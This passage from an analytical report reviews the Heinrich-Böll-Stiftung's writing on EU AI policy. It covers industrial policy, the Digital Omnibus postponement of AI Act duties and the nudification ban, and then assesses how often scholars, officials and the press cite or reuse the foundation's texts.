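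*Democratic by design* (2026), the foundation's own summary, leaves out public broadcasting and presents the other four as "Models that already work". Calabrese is more cautious, writing that evidence is still limited on which models work best in different parts of the sector and calling the report a conversation starter.

She asks the EU to favour companies with participatory governance when it awards grants and contracts, for instance through a scoring system. For services critical to democracy, lawmakers could consider ownership rules like those in aviation. She also wants civil society and academia to take part in decisions, and she calls for more research, pilot projects and a statement of political direction from the EU. Grants and contracts look like the most practical tools because they don't force any company to change its structure. But a scoring system would reward companies for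 what they write in their statutes, and her own account of OpenAI shows how much a company's practice can differ from its statutes.

### Public money for AI

In *What the European Commission's focus on AI industrial policy means*, a Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary from December 2024, Frederike Kaltheuner also considers whether public money can reduce the power of the largest companies. Kaltheuner welcomes industrial policy in principle because public investment can pay for long-term infrastructure that venture capital neglects, and governments can attach conditions to it. When the United States subsidised chip factories, companies that applied for $150 million or more had to submit plans for their workers' childcare. The European Chips Act, by contrast, attached no social or environmental conditions to its subsidies.

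She objects to the emphasis on large-scale AI. A few companies control the chips, the cloud services and much of the talent, so a European start-up that receives a grant may have to pay much of the money to them. She calls the proposed European sums meagre compared with what those companies spend, and says the evidence that AI will raise productivity is mixed. She also fears that the energy demand of large-scale AI conflicts with the EU's climate goals, and that adopting AI indiscriminately in public services could waste money and violate rights.

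Four months later the Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan, which includes supercomputers and "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing advanced AI. According to CSIS's *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, a separate facility is meant to mobilise up to €200 billion of investment. In the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP* (2025), Geese strongly supported the computing network. She argued that no European company can match its American or Chinese rivals alone, but that a public network with shared resources would be a good starting point.

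Geese and Kaltheuner both consider dependence on American companies dangerous and AI's energy use a serious threat to climate goals, and want the state to set terms. Kaltheuner would make subsidies subject to climate, labour and accountability conditions, and have trade unions and affected communities help write those conditions. Geese emphasises renewable power, strict efficiency standards and lower water use.

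Geese, Kaltheuner and Calabrese differ on what would make the investment safe. Geese thinks a lot depends on who owns the infrastructure, and she wants a clear legal preference for European cloud providers because they keep data in Europe and "do not threaten democratic governments". Kaltheuner worries about concentrated power in general, and European ownership alone would not satisfy her. Calabrese goes further, writing that European ownership matters less than how a company is organised. She describes OVHcloud, a French provider, as controlled by its management and major shareholders.

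Geese's argument is stronger on security, because a European provider is less exposed to orders from Washington, but Kaltheuner's is stronger on money. A European-owned gigafactory still needs advanced chips, and if it buys them from the dominant American suppliers, part of the subsidy goes to the companies whose power it is supposed to reduce.

There is also a tension in Geese's position. She recommends smaller models for fields such as health care and manufacturing and says that scale is not always the best answer, but gigafactories are designed for scale. Many small projects could share one, which may be what she has in mind. In *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform models* (June 2026), she said that Europe should not try to catch up with American companies in generative AI. This brings her closer to Kaltheuner, although she still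 called for heavy investment in digital infrastructure. Geese co-founded EuroStack, an initiative for European alternatives at every level from chips to applications, so she is also promoting her own project.

### From holding firm to postponement

Albrecht's presidential column of January 2025 comes closest to a statement of the foundation's own position on these companies. In it, he urged the EU and especially the German government to stand by the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. He cited JD Vance's threat that the United States might reconsider its help for Ukraine if the EU enforced its rules against X.

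Albrecht attributes the American pressure to "panic" at European regulators who have real powers. Yet he writes that enforcement is progressing slowly and that technology executives see a major opportunity in the EU's political weakness. His evidence fits opportunism better than panic. The column does not mention the AI Act, but its central demand, that governments stick to the laws they adopted together, would apply to that law too.

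Sophie al Mutawaly wrote the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* in February 2026, while lawmakers were negotiating changes to the EU AI Act. In the United States, President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold federal funds from some states. Al Mutawaly objects that the order set deadlines for challenging state laws but none for the national framework that was supposed to replace them. The order exempted state laws on child safety, but she argues that protection has to begin earlier, when developers choose a model's training data and objectives.

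The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Al Mutawaly accepts that simplification can be reasonable, but she considers this package deregulation and says that large technology companies lobbied for it. She discusses changes to the AI Act together with changes to data protection law that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The data protection changes were in a separate proposal, so her privacy objections mostly do not concern the Digital Omnibus on AI.

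Al Mutawaly's main argument is that regulation helps the industry. She reasons that people use products they trust, and they trust products that are safe and respect their privacy, so protection is "a prerequisite for widespread adoption". Her examples are clean energy and car safety, where she thinks rules led to better technology. She offers no survey, adoption figures or comparison between countries with strict and lax rules. The examples show that innovation can survive regulation, which is a weaker claim. She also mentions the AI industry's rapid growth in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law. That growth undermines both the Trump administration's complaint that state laws paralyse companies and the idea that AI needs strong regulation to spread. Trust may matter more in hospitals or public services, where a mistake is serious and people have less choice, and her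 argument would be stronger if limited to them.

Al Mutawaly also appeals to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who left the industry to speak freely and has called for strong regulation. She cites warnings by Hinton and others about lost jobs, changes in warfare and systems that humans might be unable to control. The foundation's publications rarely raise loss of control. Hinton's expertise is a good reason to take that danger seriously, but it has little bearing on the postponement, which concerns uses such as hiring, policing and border control. The rules for general-purpose models, which come closest to Hinton's concerns, had applied since August 2025.

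The case for loosening the rules owes much to Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, he warned that the EU was falling behind the United States and China in innovation, and argued that the number and complexity of its digital laws made it harder for young technology companies to grow. He later called for a pause in applying the AI Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". Al Mutawaly takes "drawbacks" to mean the dangers of AI. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional law, takes it to mean the drawbacks of regulation, which makes the demand considerably more hostile to the Act.

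Companies complained that they had too little time to prepare, and governments helped them. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, reports that Poland and Denmark favoured deregulation and that the United States threatened high tariffs. It also cites an estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier. This supports al Mutawaly's account of who pushed for the changes. The companies' complaint could still be right, because the technical standards were late and without them companies would have had to guess how to meet their duties.

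The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Parliament said in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the postponement would prevent legal uncertainty and that the Act's main provisions remained. Most of the safeguards for police, border and hiring systems that Chander and Rohrbach found too weak will now start 16 months late.

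Lawmakers also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. "Deregulation" is therefore a fair description of the amendment's effect on high-risk systems, but an incomplete description of the amendment as a whole.

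The amendment has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only postponed the problem. The civil liberties organisation ECNL says in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous proposals but still weakened fundamental rights. ECNL's objection is stronger against the permanent changes, such as the reduced public register, than against the delay. The delay does little lasting harm if the duties begin in 2027. But lawmakers have already moved the date once, and companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare.

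None of the publications featured on the technology page of the foundation's Brussels office deals with the adopted text, although a shorter or German-language piece may exist elsewhere. Calabrese's report, published two weeks after the vote, says only that simplification "could water down the existing framework". The June interview with Geese, published six days after the vote, does not mention it. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung was not among the nine organisations that had jointly asked lawmakers to reject the deal, which included Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights, according to Amnesty International's *EU*.

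## How widely are these publications cited?

Scholars cite some of the foundation's publications on AI, but the known citations are few and mostly brief. Four texts each have at least one academic citation: Marshall's and Dinar's papers on content moderation, Laranjeira de Pereira's commentary on the environment, and the 2018 report on autonomous weapons. Reprints and events are easier to document, although many involve the foundation's own offices or its political allies. It is unknown how often official documents and the press cite the publications.

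### Scholarly work

Of the four, the commentary on the environment has had the most substantial use. In *The Missing Climate Dimension in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 article in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*, Staigvilas argues that the Act neglects the climate, and cites the commentary twice. The first citation supports the statement that the Act's reporting duty covers the energy consumption of general-purpose AI models, but not their emissions or wider use of resources. The second is for the argument that the Act risks creating two tiers of AI, with oversight for systems that threaten people's rights and almost none for systems that harm the climate. Staigvilas attributes this argument to "some scholars", but his footnote names only Laranjeira de Pereira.

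The second citation is better evidence of intellectual use, because the first supports facts about energy reporting that a lawyer could have taken from the Act itself. The first still adds something to the article. Staigvilas begins by listing energy transparency among the things the Act does not require at all, but the passage that relies on the commentary is more accurate.

Griffin (2024), in *The Heteronormative Male Gaze*, interviewed 12 queer Instagram users in Berlin about the moderation of sexual content. She cites "Dinar, 2021", which matches the foundation's paper in author, year and subject, as an example of German scholarship that draws on American research to warn of discrimination. The citation helps to show a gap in empirical research, because Griffin then says that she knows of only one empirical study of the problem in Germany, based on interviews with seven TikTok creators,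 three of them German.

Griffin's results also bear on Dinar's proposal that support groups help users appeal against removals. Griffin's interviewees did not think appeals and clearer explanations were an adequate response when they considered the rules themselves biased. An appeal can correct a moderator who misapplies a rule, but it usually leaves the rule in place.

*Key to Kindness* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) is a study of a phone keyboard that warns people about toxic messages before they send them, tested with 575 participants. A single clause in its background section cites Marshall's paper and one other study for the statement that moderation after publication may disproportionately affect Black users. "May" is appropriate because Marshall relied on a handful of cases. The citation is part of the argument for warning people before they post, whereas Marshall proposes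 that platforms re-examine the post that provoked a removed reply.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's weapons report, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018), is older and has a more academic background. In it, a task force on new technologies and warfare made recommendations to the German government and armed forces, and argued that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force. Daniele Amoroso, Frank Sauer, Noel Sharkey, Lucy Suchman and Guglielmo Tamburrini, all established academics, wrote the report. At least one later scholarly article cites it. That article also cites a 2017 article on autonomous weapons that Sauer co-wrote, so the citation may owe as much to Sauer's standing in the field as to the foundation's.

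These examples come from searches for the titles of the four texts. Such searches can miss works behind paywalls, works that shorten or translate a title, and works that use an idea without naming its source. Databases that cover only reference lists would also miss Staigvilas's citation of the commentary, which appears in his footnotes but not in the list of three academic works at the end of his article. The examples show that scholars have used the texts, but not how often.

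The searches for works citing Rohrbach's article on refugees and the Tel Aviv office's backgrounder on EU regulation were never completed, so the lack of examples doesn't show how often either is cited.

In the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's backgrounder *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (2021), the legal scholar Christian Djeffal gives three reasons to regulate AI: to reduce its risks, to create the trust that helps a technology spread, and to rebalance power, for instance between employers and the workers they can monitor. He also explains why these aims can conflict. To check whether a system discriminates, a developer needs data on ethnicity, gender or religion, but privacy law requires developers to collect as little personal data as possible.

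The Technical University of Munich keeps a copy of the backgrounder in its online repository, which makes it easier to find but is not a citation. Citation counts can easily understate how much introductory texts are used, since students and officials can learn from them without citing them.

### Official documents and the press

The searches did not cover EU or national documents, so they cannot show whether officials cite the foundation. APRU describes it as connected to members of parliament, policy-makers and others involved in the EU's AI law, which is some evidence that it has access to lawmakers. But APRU is not an independent source, because it was the foundation's partner in a webinar series.

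The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Brussels and Washington offices launched the two moderation papers on 21 June 2021 with an online discussion, *Discrimination by moderation* (2021), while the EU was debating the draft Digital Services Act. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2021), the speakers included Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament. Wölken was shadow rapporteur for a committee's opinion on the draft, following the text on behalf of his political group.

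Dinar and Marshall could thus present their findings to someone working on the law. Showing that this affected the law would require an amendment or report that took up one of their more distinctive ideas. Dinar's Social Media Councils would be a good test, because few others were asking for them in that form, but the final law does not create any.

Press coverage is just as uncertain. AI Now, a research institute in the United States, lists Kaltheuner's Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary under "in the news", but the listing is only a sentence and a link to the foundation's own article, and Kaltheuner worked for AI Now. The commentary's full title addresses it to "Green and left-of-centre parties", a narrower audience than a newspaper's.

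Ekaterina Venkina's 2022 interviews have a closer connection to the press, since she conducted them for German media outlets while on one of the foundation's fellowships. They show that the foundation can support journalism on AI, but not that journalists cover its publications.

### Reprints and events

The interview with Sarah Chander is the clearest case of another publisher reusing one of the foundation's texts. Three weeks after it first appeared, the Green European Journal reprinted it as Chen and Chander (2021), in *Automating Bias?*, with a note that the foundation had published it first. The Green European Foundation publishes the journal, so the reprint probably reached many people who already sympathised with the Greens.

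The foundation's offices also share texts with one another. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2021) published Marshall's paper through its Brussels and Washington offices, and the paper also appears on the site of the foundation's Gunda Werner Institute. A German translation, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Misogynoir* (2022), followed in November 2022. The foundation's Polish site carries the commentary on the environment in English. The translation probably did the most to widen the readership. Because of the other copies, anyone who measures reach by counting web pages will count the same text several times.

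The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists Marshall's moderation paper in its citation library, and European Sources Online, a catalogue of material on European affairs, lists Dinar's (2021). The editors presumably expected researchers to find the papers useful, but the listings do not show whether any researchers did.

Partnerships can take the foundation's work to people who would not otherwise look for it. The webinar series on regulating AI is probably the best example, because APRU's members are universities around the Pacific with no tie to European Green politics. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Empire of AI meets European democracy* (2026) probably had a more local audience. In this 90-minute event in Brussels on 22 April, Karen Hao and Alexandra Geese discussed how the EU could build on its digital laws.

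Hao's book on OpenAI was a bestseller, so many people may have come to hear her rather than because they knew the foundation's work. Attendance figures for the conversation and the webinars would help, but high attendance would be evidence of interest in the speakers more than in any publication.

### Why agreement is not influence

Lawmakers changed the AI Act in some of the ways the foundation's authors wanted. For example, the final text bans part of predictive policing, as Chander had urged. But Chander was a senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights, which was itself campaigning for changes to the draft. Djeffal's reading list includes an article that Chander wrote with Ella Jakubowska for European Digital Rights, calling for major changes to prevent discrimination and mass surveillance. It was published on 28 April 2021, one day before the foundation published Chander's interview.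 If Chander's arguments persuaded lawmakers, they more likely did so through her organisation's campaign than through the interview.

Two of the foundation's main criticisms of the Act came too late to influence the original text. Laranjeira de Pereira's commentary appeared in April 2024, after Parliament had adopted the Act, and Rohrbach's article appeared that October, after the Act had entered into force. Both could still affect standards, enforcement or later amendments. The 2022 comparison of European and Brazilian bills had also covered the environment, so the foundation had some presence in the earlier debate.

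Almost two years before the commentary, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, had published much of the environmental case in *The EU's AI Act* (2022). In it, Nikolett Aszódi wrote that voluntary codes of conduct "can hardly be considered an adequate response" to a technology that uses so many resources. She wanted environmental risk to help determine which systems count as high-risk, and organisations to monitor and disclose the resources their AI consumes. She also pointed out that the Commission had said in its 2020 white paper that AI's environmental impact needed attention throughout the technology's life cycle.

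Parliament adopted binding environmental duties in June 2023, a year after Aszódi's article. The article may have influenced that decision, but the timing does not prove it. Staigvilas reports that Parliament's environment committee had proposed similar measures, including the disclosure of energy use and emissions, in an opinion he dates to January 2022. The committee may therefore have reached its position before AlgorithmWatch published the article, though the organisation could have lobbied committee members earlier.

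Staigvilas's article also gives some indication of whom legal scholars credit. He names AlgorithmWatch in the main text, calls it "particularly outspoken" and devotes most of a paragraph to its criticism. Laranjeira de Pereira and the foundation appear only in the footnotes. Staigvilas cites researchers at Harvard for the broader argument that the EU's climate and digital policies are not aligned, and a paper by Kai Ebert and colleagues on the energy that models use after training. The article does not mention European Digital Rights, but its subject is the climate, so it cannot show how much credit that organisation receives for its work on surveillance.

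Even a prominent citation can be inaccurate. Staigvilas dates AlgorithmWatch's article to December 2023 and places it during the trilogue, but it appeared in summer 2022 and criticises the Commission's draft. He also attributes to it a quotation about AI infrastructure that is not in the online version. Anyone using his footnote to trace who influenced the negotiations would get the order of events wrong.

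Dinar may also have had a small indirect influence on the literature on content moderation. Griffin cited Dinar on the risk of discrimination, and Golunova (2025), in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, cites Griffin and another researcher, Dias Oliva, for the point that algorithms are insensitive to how LGBTQI+ people communicate. Later authors often cite a newer study instead of the older work it cites when the newer study has its own interviews or data.

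Djeffal's backgrounder also criticised something that lawmakers later changed, but there is no evidence that it influenced them. He rightly objected that the draft's definition of AI included "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods", terms broad enough to cover software that nobody would normally call AI. Lawmakers later dropped the list containing those terms. They explain in recital 12 of the final Act that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations on AI, which suggests that the new definition came from that work.
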